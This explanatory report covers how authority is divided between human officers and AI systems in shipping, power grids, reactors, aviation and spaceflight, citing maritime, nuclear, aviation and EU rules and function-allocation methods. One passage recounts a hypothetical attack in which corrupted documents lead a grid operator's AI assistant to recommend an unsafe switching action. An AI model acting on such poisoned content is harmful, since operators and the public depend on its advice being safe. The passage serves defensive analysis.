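# Dividing authority between human officers and AI systems in shared infrastructure control

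## Officers, AI systems and the infrastructure they share

Small crews run ships, power grids, nuclear plants, aircraft and spacecraft, and have used automation for decades. AI systems can also recognise objects, choose manoeuvres and, in the newest designs, plan their own work. Dividing authority between a crew and these systems means deciding, for each task, who may act, who may stop the action and who answers for the result. *Officers* are the qualified crew members on duty who may command the equipment, such as a ship's master, a reactor operator, a grid dispatcher or a pilot. Officers, their company and the regulator are together the AI's *overseers*, the people it should answer to.

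A watch at two in the morning on a Japanese coastal cargo ship of 749 gross tons shows the difficulty. Such a ship normally has six people standing navigation watches, in three shifts of two. In *MEGURI2040 Fully Autonomous Ship Program Solving Social Issues by Developing World-leading Technologies* (2026), from the Japanese shipping company NYK, Satoru Kuwahara, who directs the Japanese consortium developing autonomous ships, explains that a navigation system could replace one person in each pair. In this example, a single officer stands watch with a system like the one NYK has installed on a car carrier. The system identifies surrounding vessels by image recognition and radar, computes a course that avoids collision and steers that course under the crew's supervision. The crew can switch to manual steering immediately.

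Suppose a fishing boat crosses ahead and the system begins a turn to starboard, but the officer thinks she saw a second boat on that side, without lights. May the system start the turn without asking her? May she cancel it, or must she call the master first? If she takes the wheel and hits something, is she responsible, or is the company that removed her colleague? Kuwahara, who has served at sea, makes a fair case for the machine by pointing to the limits of a night lookout and to the way eyesight and concentration fade with age. But his design also lets people step in when traffic is dense or the system becomes unstable, so the lone officer may have to take back control when the ship is most difficult to handle.

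### The settings

The same questions arise beyond a ship's bridge. In a nuclear control room, a shift of operators works under a supervisor. Specialists elsewhere can advise by telephone, but the shift has to handle the first minutes of a fault itself. Two pilots on an airliner can talk to air traffic control, but nobody can come aboard to help them. A crew on its way to Mars would have a mission control on Earth, though as the crew neared Mars, radio messages could take twenty minutes each way.

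According to *A-CPES* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for governing AI agents on power grids, dispatchers in grid control rooms decide which optimisation problem to solve in the current cycle, find a way out when the problem has no solution, turn a solution into a safe sequence of switching orders, and negotiate with outside parties over power those parties can add or shed. Licensed dispatchers do all of this themselves. Wind and solar generation require them to do it more often, and the number of dispatchers cannot grow as fast. Japanese coastal shipping has a similar problem with its ageing seafarers, and in both industries the shortage is a large part of the argument for handing work to machines.

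In all five settings, a few people do the work under a strict order of rank, and outside help comes mostly as advice. Harm can come within minutes from a collision, a stall, a cabin fire or an overloaded power line that trips and overloads the next. The settings differ in whether operators can safely stop, which matters a great deal for dividing authority. A ship in open water can often slow down and wait, but an aircraft cannot stop in the air, and a grid operator who switches off the supply causes the harm they are there to prevent. A company therefore cannot simply copy a ship's division of authority into a cockpit.

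### Authority, control, ability and responsibility

Saying that an officer is "in charge" can mean four different things. *Authority* is the recognised right to decide on an action or carry it out. *Control* is the power to make the equipment do something, with or without the right to. *Ability* is having what is needed to control the equipment well, including skill, time, tools and people. *Responsibility* is the duty to answer for the outcome.

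The right to operate a function is separate from the right to change who operates it. A navigation system might steer all night yet have no right to hand back the steering or take it over. It could only propose a change, and the officer would decide. A document that names only who steers leaves out who can change that, which is what matters when something goes wrong.

An officer can have authority without control. Suppose a ship's master, whose right to steer nobody disputes, sees the ship turning toward a shoal and presses the button for manual steering. She turns the wheel, but the ship keeps turning toward the shoal because the system has not yet released the rudder. It is worse if the officer believes the system is steering when it has already switched to standby, because then neither is steering. Some car designers guard against this by making the automation give up control only after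 it senses the driver's hands on the wheel or a foot on a pedal.

Responsibility without authority is harder to notice, and a company can create it with a single page of standing orders. The orders might forbid the lone watchkeeper to cancel an avoidance turn without the master's consent, yet name her as the person who answers for collisions. If the ship strikes the unlit boat while she is telephoning the master's cabin, she faces the inquiry over a decision that the orders had taken away from her. This is unfair to her, and it takes pressure off the people at the company who wrote the orders and could have prevented the accident.

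A rule of proportion covers both cases. For any function, an officer should not answer for more than she has the right to decide, and should not have the right to decide more than she is able to carry out:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Nobody can measure these as quantities. The rule is a check to make for each function, and it is most useful when someone proposes a change in crewing. When the system serves as second watchkeeper, the officer's ability includes the system. If the system becomes unavailable, her ability shrinks at once, but her authority and responsibility do not change. Kuwahara also suggests that seafarers with a Class 6 licence, the entry level for Japanese coastal ships, might operate Class 4 vessels with help from the system and from shore. Under the rule, this is sound while that help is available, but not if it stops.

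Lawmakers sometimes break the inequality on purpose. A car may brake by itself because the driver is too slow, but regulation requires that the driver keep the right to override the braking. The new MASS Code for autonomous ships leaves the master with overall responsibility at all times, even when not on board, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*.

The machine fits this scheme only in part, because it can have ability and control, and overseers can grant it authority, but it cannot answer to an inquiry. Its share of the responsibility therefore falls on people. Usually the makers are responsible for its correct behaviour within the state of the art, and the officers are responsible for using it as the manual prescribes.

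### Three kinds of system

People can grant a machine authority in proportion to its ability only if they can assess that ability, which is harder for some kinds of machine than for others.

A *fixed controller* follows rules that engineers wrote and that do not change in service. One example is an autopilot that moves a ship's rudder to reduce the difference between the actual heading and the ordered one. Another is a circuit that shuts down a reactor when a measured value passes a set limit.

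A *learned controller* gets its behaviour from training on data or in simulation. Training adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the controller performs well. Engineers can freeze the weights before the controller goes into service. Real installations often combine learned parts with other parts. For example, a learned part may recognise a vessel in an image, while another part, perhaps with written rules, decides how to avoid it.

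A *language-model agent* takes a goal in words, plans its own steps and acts through software tools. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent works in a loop. The agent takes in the state of its surroundings, reasons about what to do, issues a command or calls a tool, and updates its memory with the result. It repeats these steps until some condition ends the run. Unlike traditional automation, it can put together sequences of actions that no engineer wrote beforehand. Errors can accumulate from one round to the next, and some actions may be irreversible.

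Zhang and colleagues conclude that engineers can review, test and seal a version of a fixed controller, or of a learned one with frozen weights, before anyone relies on it, because it does not change. In this sense such systems "are equipment, not people". An agent does not stay fixed in this way, because what it does on a given round depends on what it has read, what it remembers, which tools it can call and which other agents it has given work to. Suppose a grid company tests an agent on Monday against two hundred simulated faults (an illustrative number). By Thursday the weights are the same, but the agent has read a new outage notice and stored a note from Wednesday's shift saying that a certain alarm is usually false, so Monday's results may no longer describe how it behaves.

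Zhang and colleagues overstate the case, though, when they call frozen controllers exhaustively testable. A camera at sea will record more scenes than anyone can stage, and a controller with frozen weights can still fail on a new one. Freezing does ensure that the controller in service is the one engineers tested, and it gives them a good chance of reproducing any failure they find. These benefits last only until the supplier sends an update. A company could also gain a good deal by freezing an agent's memory and list of tools, but the agent would still have to read current measurements and documents, which shape a good part of its behaviour.

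### Where AI advises, where it acts and where it runs only on a simulator

Commercial ships use AI in both advisory and active roles, and the advisory role is already fairly common. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Navigation's Advocates Put a Premium on Human Skill*, Torsten Pedersen took Orca AI, a watchkeeping aid, from limited trials to 100 ships at the shipowner Seaspan. His team also used its data to review how captains manoeuvred on arrival and departure, and saw immediate safety improvements. Pedersen ran the rollout, so someone with less at stake still needs to confirm the improvement. In 2025, the chemical tanker CB Pacific began a year-long trial of a pilot aid that turns radar data into alerts ranked by priority, according to Digital Watch's *Advanced Pilot Assistance System enters year-long trial on CB Pacific*.

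An AI system that only gives advice can still affect the equipment. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, describes a hypothetical case in which an attacker corrupts the documents that a grid operator's AI assistant consults. The assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but plausible, and the operator, who is short of time and tired of alarms, accepts it. The operator has full authority throughout but lacks the time and information to use it well.

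One ship can have systems in both roles. The car carrier on which NYK installed its navigation system also has a system that uses radar wave data to propose a course and speed that would reduce the ship's motion. The navigator decides whether to follow the proposal, while the navigation system steers by itself. Whether such a ship "has autonomous AI" therefore depends on which function is meant.

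The clearest cases of AI that acts are four Japanese ships in MEGURI2040, a programme that The Nippon Foundation launched in 2020. The Japanese government certified the first, the 500-passenger ferry Olympia Dream Seto, on 5 December 2025, and it began regular service as an autonomous ship on 11 December, according to The Nippon Foundation's *World’s 1st Automated Passenger Ferry (MASS) Enters Commercial Service* (2025). After the ferry passed its first inspection in July, a person still had to intervene in every task of the navigation system. Passing a second inspection in December allowed it to sail as an autonomous ship with its own crew and without the developers aboard. The container ship Genbu, which runs between Kobe and Tokyo, passed its government inspection on 28 January 2026 and entered service two days later (The Nippon Foundation, *World’s 1st Automated Coastal Container Vessel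 (MASS) Enters Commercial Service*, 2026). By August, all four ships were on regular commercial routes, with two support centres ashore (The Nippon Foundation, 2026).

The foundation calls these ships equivalent to "Level 4", a car industry term for driving that is fully automatic in a designated area and under certain conditions. The ships still have crews on the bridge. Genbu's systems navigate from berth to berth while the crew monitors them and can take control, according to Riviera's *ClassNK awards first MASS notation to coastal container ship*. The ferry would use its automatic functions more fully as the crew grew familiar with them, according to The Nippon Foundation's *World’s First Fully Autonomous Passenger Ferry to Start Commercial Service in Japan*. Someone judging the division of authority would most want to know how many hours a ship sails under automatic control and how often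 the crew steps in, but a certificate only establishes what the ship may do.

Outside Japan the picture is a mixture of equipment in use and paper milestones:

- HiNAS Control, from the South Korean company Avikus, suggests routes and speeds and also controls steering and engine speed automatically. ABS (2025), an American classification society (a body that inspects and certifies ships), took part in a study of fuel savings that used performance data from ships fitted with it, so the system is at sea. The Norwegian society DNV has since given it type approval, which lets owners install it without further verification, as The Maritime Executive's *Japan and South Korea Advance Autonomous Navigation* (2026) reports. Type approval is a permission and does not count ships.
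- ABS certified a Chinese navigation system for the 82,000-ton bulk carrier CS Jinan on 4 December 2025, after tests on the ship itself, according to Shanghai government's *China's autonomous navigation system certified by American Bureau of Shipping* (2025). This too is a certificate.
- In Singapore on 29 April 2026, the car carrier Elder Leader took part in a demonstration of whether its navigation system could exchange data with the port's systems, described in NYK's *Car Carrier Elder Leader Conducts Demonstration Trial of Autonomous Navigation System Integration* (2026).
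- A bridge that stands empty during quiet ocean passages is at the stage of a concept study, which Avikus, ABS, a shipbuilder and the shipowner Polaris agreed to undertake, according to MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026).

Machines have controlled aircraft for much longer, and airliners fly for hours under autopilot. But an ordinary autopilot is a fixed controller, so that history doesn't provide evidence about learned controllers or agents in a cockpit. Nor do the Japanese ships provide evidence about AI in a reactor control room or a spacecraft.

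Language-model agents for power grids have so far worked mainly with simulators. RTE, which operates the French high-voltage grid, has built an interface that lets an agent use its simulation software. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) reports that in preliminary tests an agent carried out an N-1 analysis, the standard check of whether the grid stays within its limits if any single element fails. The agent loaded a network model, listed the possible failures, ran the simulation and retrieved the violations. It did this on standard test networks and on models as large as RTE's real grid, but it controlled no live equipment. Picault and Goubet had not yet measured how often the agent gets such work right, and they want an expert to validate any critical action. Zhang and colleagues found few prototypes elsewhere in the energy sector,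 and those also acted on simulators, while licensed dispatchers controlled the live grid.

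## What the law reserves for a human

A company needs to know which powers it may not give to an AI system before it decides which ones to give. No single law lists them. Most rules specify who must be in command, or a power that person must keep, and the designer has to work out what the AI system may do beyond that. Some of these rules are binding now, some will become binding in a few years, and some are only advice.

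### One master, with the means to intervene

Shipping has rules written for exactly this problem, in IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the Code on 21 May 2026 as resolution MSC.595(111). Under paragraph 8.7, every autonomous ship should have a human master who is responsible for it in every mode of operation and has the means to intervene. Paragraph 14.2.1, which makes the master responsible at all times, adds the details:

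- Several masters may succeed one another on a voyage, but only one is responsible at any given time.
- The master may be on board or in a remote operations centre, from which people operate some or all of the ship's functions.
- If there are crew or any other persons on board, the master should be on board too.
- A master who takes over command from a remote centre should first have enough time to understand the situation and become familiar with the ship.

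Read literally, the rule on physical presence requires the master to be on board if even one technician is, so an owner could not leave three deckhands on a highly automated ship and move the master to an office ashore.

Paragraph 14.2.1 limits each ship to one master at a time but does not prevent one person from being master of several ships. Under the Code, a remote centre may operate several ships, though the flag state (the country that registers the ship) may need to review its approval when the centre takes on a second one. An owner could therefore propose a single master ashore for several ships with nobody aboard. The flag state would have to judge whether that master could still intervene in each of them, especially if two had trouble at once.

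The rules also cover other officers. Under paragraph 8.7, all crew and remote operators who manage the ship's autonomous operations should be able to interpret the system's outputs, supervise it and override it if required, and should always be prepared to take over from it. Standing orders that forbid a lone watchkeeper to cancel an avoidance turn without the master's consent would be hard to reconcile with that provision.

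Under paragraph 16.4.1, a navigation system should also be unable to use or change a voyage plan until the master has verified and approved it. If the system drafts the plan, it should present the draft in a form the master can approve.

Once the master has approved a plan, the system may follow the route within preset limits of deviation and alter course or speed to avoid a collision. The Code does not require the master's approval for each such turn. When conditions call for a departure from the plan, the system should alert the master. On the coastal ship's night watch, the system could start its turn to starboard without asking, but it would need approval for a new route around the fishing fleet. An avoiding turn that grows into a long detour falls between these two cases. A company can settle this in advance by setting how far from the planned track the system can go before it has to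 call the master, say half a mile.

The navigation provisions are easier to set aside than the rules on the master. A flag state can agree to waive chapters of the part of the Code that contains paragraph 16.4.1, whereas paragraphs 8.7 and 14.2.1 are in a part that applies in all cases. The Code also has no separate provisions on delegating the master's duties. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session* records the committee's decision that it did not need them "at this stage". For now, delegation on each ship is set out largely in the task allocation summary that accompanies its certificate.

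### When the Code will bind

The Code took effect on 1 July 2026. It is not mandatory, so its provisions use "should", but a government can still write them into national law. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030, for entry into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations called that timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036, according to the IMO committee's report. The working group on autonomous ships acknowledged that 2032 was ambitious but kept its 2030 target for adoption, which it may revisit.

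The committee next meets from 14 to 18 December 2026, so that session cannot yet have changed any of this. Its invitation, IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026), does not include a mandatory MASS Code among the amendments that governments will consider for adoption. Instead, the committee plans to have the working group design an experience-building phase, in which governments report how the voluntary Code works in practice.

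The Code applies only to cargo ships under chapter I of SOLAS, the main international treaty on ship safety, so it does not cover the Japanese passenger ferry Olympia Dream Seto. SOLAS generally applies to international voyages, so a cargo ship trading only along the Japanese coast would also fall outside the Code unless Japan chose to apply it. IMO intends to base the mandatory version of the Code on the voluntary one, so a company designing a ship now has good reason to follow it.

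Older treaties still bind ships that fall within their scope. The convention on seafarers' training and watchkeeping, STCW, requires the officer of the watch to be physically present on the bridge or in a directly associated location, such as the chartroom. The MASS Code lets a flag state treat a remote operations centre as such a location. One delegation objected that nobody had enough experience with these centres to decide this. A company that plans to move its watchkeepers ashore should therefore get the flag state's decision in writing, and shouldn't assume that other countries will read the convention the same way.

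### The master's authority against the owner

A master also has authority that the shipowner cannot take away. Regulation 34-1 in chapter V of SOLAS forbids the owner, the charterer, the operating company or anyone else to prevent or restrict a decision that the master judges necessary for safety of life at sea and protection of the marine environment. The International Safety Management (ISM) Code, which SOLAS makes binding on ships, requires the company to state this overriding authority in its safety management system, the procedures it uses to run its ships. Under the MASS Code, companies should maintain the same principle on autonomous ships.

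Software makes the principle harder to maintain. An owner who wanted to restrict a master used to have to give an order, which the master could refuse, but can now do it with a setting. For example, the company's office might configure the navigation system to keep to at least 14 knots so that the ship reaches its berth on time, when the master wants to slow to 8 knots in fog (illustrative figures). The setting is only a default if she can change the speed from the bridge, but if only the office can unlock it, the owner has restricted her decision without giving an order, on any sensible reading of SOLAS. The regulation covers anyone else as well as the owner, so it would also apply to a software supplier whose update removed her access.

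The master's authority under SOLAS covers only safety and the environment. The owner may still choose the port, the cargo and, in safe conditions, the speed. The owner also employs the master, who might not use her authority if she expects to lose her job for it. A company that wants to respect that authority should let her change any setting that affects safety without having to justify the change beforehand.

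### Reactors, aircraft and spacecraft

US law reserves the controls of a nuclear reactor for licensed people. Section 50.54 of the federal nuclear regulations, part of the Part 50 rules for existing plants, requires a licensed operator at the controls whenever the reactor is operating. Under Part 53, a new set of rules for advanced reactors, the company that holds the plant's licence may still let only operators, senior operators and generally licensed reactor operators manipulate the controls, with one stated exception, according to eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The company must also appoint senior operators to supervise at plants where limiting the effects of an accident depends on human action.

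The rule restricts which people may work the controls, but its use of "anyone" does not plainly bar a machine. Unlicensed automatic circuits have shut down reactors for decades. Part 53 defines automation as a device or system that accomplishes a function or task, partially or fully. A learned controller that adjusts reactor power could count as equipment the operator uses, or using it could count as letting something unlicensed manipulate the controls. A plant owner would need an answer from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) before relying on either reading.

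Part 53 is law, but it is still changing. The NRC published the final rule on 30 March 2026, and it took effect on 29 April, according to American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule Overview and Implications* (2026). Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors* explains that companies may choose it instead of the older licensing routes in Parts 50 and 52. The NRC's *Effective Dates for Sections of Title 10* (2026) lists a further change to Part 53 from 15 May, and its *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) proposes a separate set of rules for very small reactors. A designer should check which part a plant will use, and that part's current text, before settling the operators' duties.

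Aviation law is simpler. Section 91.3 of the US flight rules makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority on its operation. In an emergency that requires immediate action, that pilot may depart from the flight rules as far as it demands. Under the international rules of the air, the pilot in command is responsible whether or not they are handling the controls. This rule fits an autopilot equally well, though its drafters were presumably thinking of a captain whose first officer is flying. US certification rules for large airliners also require a quick way for each pilot to disconnect the autopilot, which gives pilots the means to exercise their authority.

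A spacecraft must meet NASA's human-rating requirements before it carries the agency's astronauts. The 2017 edition, NPR 8705.2C, requires that the crew be able to operate and control the spacecraft where this is necessary for the mission or to prevent a catastrophe. The crew must also be able to override higher-level automation manually, unless switching to manual control would itself cause a catastrophe. During launch, however, the automated system must start an abort on its own if it detects that the rocket is about to fail catastrophically, because the crew might not react in time.

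### Power grids and other plants

The EU AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, is the closest thing to a rule for AI in European grid control rooms. Point 2 of its Annex III classes an AI system as high-risk if it is meant to be a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to the danger of over-relying on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. Article 26 requires the company using the system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

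A grid company should first check whether its AI counts as a safety component. Recital 55 of the Act describes safety components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. A system that monitors a water main for dangerous pressure clearly fits this description. An agent that plans switching orders may not, because it helps to run the grid, even though one bad order could black out a city. The EU regulates ships' equipment and aircraft mainly under separate laws for those sectors, so Articles 14 and 26 do not apply to them directly.

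The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, including those for electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

Operators of any plant can also use the guidance *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight other agencies from the US and six allied countries. Operational technology is the equipment that monitors and controls physical processes. The agencies observe that companies typically use predictive machine learning close to the equipment and use language models in business networks, perhaps on data exported from the plant.

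The agencies advise against letting language models make safety decisions in operational technology. One good reason is that engineers usually build randomness into these models, so the same input can produce different outputs, and an operator cannot count on the model to repeat the answer it gave in testing. The agencies also warn that people who rely too much on AI may overlook safety information that the AI missed and lose the skill to run the equipment by hand.

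| Rule | Who holds authority | What the machine may do alone | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASS Code | One human master at a time, on board if anyone is | Follow an approved voyage plan within preset limits, and avoid collisions | Not yet, and not before 2032 on IMO's timetable |
| SOLAS and ISM Code | The master, over the owner, on safety and the environment | Not specified by the rule on the master's authority | Yes |
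| US reactor rules, Parts 50 and 53 | Licensed operators | Shut down the reactor automatically; the wording does not settle whether AI may adjust its power | Yes, under whichever part the plant uses |
| Flight rules | The pilot in command | Fly on autopilot, which each pilot can disconnect | Yes |
| NASA human rating | The crew, with support from the ground | Abort a failing launch, and keep control where a manual takeover would be catastrophic | Yes, for NASA's programmes, which can seek waivers |
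| EU AI Act | Names no commander, but requires a trained overseer with authority | Act while the overseer can disregard, reverse or stop it | High-risk duties from December 2027 and August 2028 |
| CISA guidance | Names no commander | Nothing specified, but language models should not make safety decisions | No |

### Blame without control

Most of these rules put a named person in charge, which may protect the public without being fair to that person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator nearest to a failure in a highly automated system may absorb the blame for something they had little control over, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. This protects the technology's reputation and draws attention away from its designers.

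Elish's cases include the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. At Three Mile Island, a control panel light led operators to think that a valve had closed, when it only showed that the valve had received the signal to close. On the Air France flight, the autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable instruments. Both crews made serious mistakes, but Elish complains that public accounts dwelt on those mistakes and paid less attention to the systems that had made them likely.

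A rule that makes the master responsible "at all times" could have the same effect. The best reply is that responsibility has to come with the time, information and means to exercise it, and the MASS Code provides for all three. Under paragraph 8.7.4, officers should have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation and take control. Under the Code, software should also let them take over quickly enough to minimise risk. The organisations that develop, deploy or operate the software should be accountable for it, and the software should be traceable to them.

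This only partly answers Elish, because the Code does not make the master's responsibility depend on these conditions. Suppose a master ashore gets an alert twenty seconds before a collision and needs a minute to understand what is happening. The company has not given her the ample time that paragraph 8.7.4 calls for, but under paragraph 14.2.1 she is still responsible for the ship. The Code gives no figure for "ample", so the company could claim afterwards that twenty seconds was enough.

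Saudi Arabia proposed adding material on how people and automation interact, but the IMO committee postponed it to the experience-building phase, according to the IMO report. During the same debate, one country wanted the preamble to emphasise liability, including possible strict liability for highly autonomous ships. Strict liability requires a party to pay for harm even without proof that it was at fault, so if the law placed this duty on the owner, victims could get compensation without showing that the master had made a mistake. The preamble IMO adopted does not mention liability.

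Even before the law changes, a company can write down, for every function it places under an officer's responsibility, how much warning she will get, what she will see and which control she will use, and then test whether these are enough. If they are not, it should change the design or not assign the function to the AI system. It can also state in writing, in advance, that it is responsible for any shortfall. This would not remove the master's legal responsibility, but it would give an inquiry evidence of what the company had promised her.

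## Assigning each function to the officers or the AI

After a company has worked out which powers the law keeps for people, it still has to decide who does everything else. Engineers call this *function allocation*: assigning each function, such as keeping a lookout or starting a generator, to people, machines or both. The nuclear industry has a well-documented version because anyone applying to build a reactor in the United States has to show the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) how they made each choice. *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012) sets out how NRC staff check this work. *Addressing Function Allocation for the Digital Transformation* (Kovesdi, 2022) traces the method to a 1983 NRC report that aimed for an "orderly" and "rational" approach. A shipowner or a grid company can follow most of the same steps.

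### Listing the functions

The list of functions starts from goals, because engineers who start from their existing equipment will probably reproduce the existing division of work. A nuclear plant has two goals, to protect the public and to generate power. Under the NRC guide, the applicant breaks each goal down into high-level functions, then into processes, systems and components. For example, protecting the public requires removing heat from the reactor. One way to do that is to pump in cool water while letting hot water out. This requires the pressure relief system, which needs a particular relief valve. The applicant can then sensibly discuss whether a person or a machine should open the valve.

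Mitsubishi Heavy Industries' *Functional Requirements Analysis and Function Allocation Implementation Plan*, written for a large pressurised water reactor, follows the same order. It starts with goals, then covers critical functions, the plant configurations that can perform each function, and finally whether people, machines or both should carry out the actions.

For each high-level function, the applicant also describes its purpose and the signs by which anyone can follow it. For the function of keeping enough electrical power on a ship, the description might read:

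- Purpose: to keep steering, propulsion and navigation supplied.
- The ship needs it when demand comes close to what the running generators can supply.
- It is available when a standby generator has starting air and no fault.
- It is operating when that generator is turning at the right speed and carrying load.
- It is achieving its purpose when the ship has spare power again.
- It can end when demand has fallen enough for one generator fewer.

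Engineers should list the signals that show whether a function is being carried out before anyone proposes an AI system, because whoever performs the function and whoever supervises it will both need them. If only the AI system can detect whether a new generator is carrying load, the engineer on duty can't tell whether the AI system has failed.

Some functions need neither a person nor a computer. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role* (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a literature review by NRC staff, gives two examples from nuclear power. In large water-cooled reactors, the nuclear reaction slows down as the reactor gets hotter. The second example is cooling after a tube bursts in a steam generator. The protection system shuts down the reactor automatically, or an operator does it by hand if that fails, and the operator then follows a procedure to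 isolate the damaged steam generator. Meanwhile, natural circulation moves cooling water over the fuel without anyone controlling the flow. The circulation still depends partly on people, since a maintenance crew could impair it by leaving a valve closed.

### Settling the functions that leave no choice

Dickerson and colleagues reduce function allocation to two questions: whether a machine must perform the whole function, for instance because safety requires it, and whether a machine can. The answer to both is rarely yes, so people and machines share most functions.

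The NRC guide does not make this a separate step, but it gives criteria for deciding, and a company will avoid some disagreements by applying them first. The clearest reason to automate an action is that it must happen quickly. If something has to happen within seconds of a pump stopping, the guide recommends automating it, because operators are unlikely to notice and act that fast. Highly repetitive or very precise actions are also good candidates.

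The law requires people to keep some functions, such as the master's approval of a voyage plan. Under the guide, people should also keep functions that need human knowledge and judgement, that keep them aware enough of the plant to take over, or that prevent boredom. Maintaining awareness and preventing boredom are reasons to leave a person with work that a machine might do better. These reasons are easy to overlook when comparing performance, so a company that relies on them should write them down.

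Sometimes a function belongs on both lists because it requires a faster response than a person can give but is too important to take away from a person. The company then has to change the operation. For example, a ship that has ten seconds (an illustrative figure) to avoid a small boat in a crowded channel can slow down to give the officer more time.

The applicant has to give a technical basis for every allocation. Under the guide, the basis can be performance demands, human and machine abilities, existing practice, operating experience, regulation, technical feasibility or cost. An applicant's file that never mentions cost is probably incomplete, because much of the case for automated ships is based on the shortage of crew.

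### Dividing the rest by ability

The oldest guide to the remaining functions is a list that the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues published in 1951, in a report on air traffic control. As Dickerson and colleagues reproduce it, people are better at:

- detecting faint sights and sounds
- perceiving patterns of light and sound
- improvising and using flexible procedures
- storing large amounts of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part
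- reasoning inductively
- exercising judgement

Machines are better at:

- responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely
- repetitive work
- storing information briefly and then erasing it
- reasoning deductively, including calculation
- doing many things at once

Several of these entries are out of date. Computers now store large amounts of information better than people do, and the system on the coastal ship's bridge recognises vessels in images. Language-model agents can improvise, though whether they should is a separate question. Dickerson and colleagues suggest that the list may no longer have a role in allocation, but conclude that comparing the strengths and limits of people and machines can still guide it, which seems right. A company should ask Fitts's question about its own officers and equipment rather than about humans and machines in general. For example,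 it needs to know how often its officers, at two in the morning, spot an unlit boat that its camera misses, and how often the camera spots one that they miss.

A more basic limitation of the list is that it assigns each task to either the officers or the AI, while on most bridges and in most control rooms both work on the same task.

### Levels of automation

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank offered a way to describe the cases in between in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remotely operated undersea vehicles. In the wording that later authors generally use, their ten levels are roughly these:

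1. The person does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

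Engineers often call level 5 "management by consent" and level 6 "management by exception", but the second term can mislead. Dickerson and colleagues use it to mean that the machine acts and notifies the operator, who then has a set time to intervene. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the operator's time to veto comes before the action. This difference matters little for a small course change but a great deal when a grid controller is about to cut power to a hospital.

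The NRC guide has a shorter scale: manual control, shared operation, operation by consent, operation by exception and full automation. Under its "operation by consent", staff direct the automation to take control of a function and then supervise it closely. An officer who switches on the navigation system at the start of her watch has consented in this sense, but at level 5 of the longer scale she would have to consent to every turn. Because a phrase or a level number is so easy to misread, a company should write out who does what, in which order, and how long each has.

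### Stages of automation

A single number also can't show differences within a function. For example, a system that finds and tracks every nearby vessel without help but never suggests a manoeuvre has no obvious place on the ten-level scale. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens addressed this problem in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000) by splitting a function into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting) and letting designers choose a level of automation for each. The tracking system would have a high level for acquiring information, perhaps also for analysing it, and a low level for deciding and acting.

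They were comfortable with a high level of automation for acquiring and analysing information, if the automation is reliable. They advised more caution about automating decisions where mistakes would have serious consequences, unless a person would have no time to respond. This view is now close to a consensus. Dickerson and colleagues report that nearly all the works in the NRC staff's review that discussed keeping people involved supported leaving decisions to people.

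Leaving the decision to the officer protects her authority less than it appears to, because that decision depends on the earlier stages. If the system classifies the echo from an unlit fishing boat as a wave, the officer will choose between courses that were all planned without accounting for the boat. The system will have made an important part of her decision during analysis. A company that wants officers to decide also has to give them a way to see what the earlier stages left out.

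The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) combines levels and stages in one scale. The 2024 issue of its concept paper on machine learning has six steps:

- **1A:** the AI helps a person acquire or analyse information.
- **1B:** it helps a person decide.
- **2A:** it carries out decisions and actions that a person directs, with a division of tasks fixed in advance.
- **2B:** it decides and acts under a person's supervision, and the two can redivide the tasks as they work.
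- **3A:** it decides and acts by itself, and a person steps in when alerted.
- **3B:** it decides and acts without supervision.

The person keeps full authority up to level 2A and has less at each level above it. The paper gives detailed guidance only for levels 1 and 2. EASA proposed formal specifications in late 2025, so an applicant should check the levels in the latest text.

EASA's scale does not apply to ships, but trying it on one is useful. The system that suggests a course and speed to reduce the ship's motion is clearly 1B. The collision avoidance system is harder to place because it decides and acts under supervision, as at 2B, but doesn't change how work is divided between it and the officer. EASA combines how much the machine does and how flexibly it works with the officer in one step, although a machine can be advanced in one and primitive in the other.

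### What the MASS Code requires on paper

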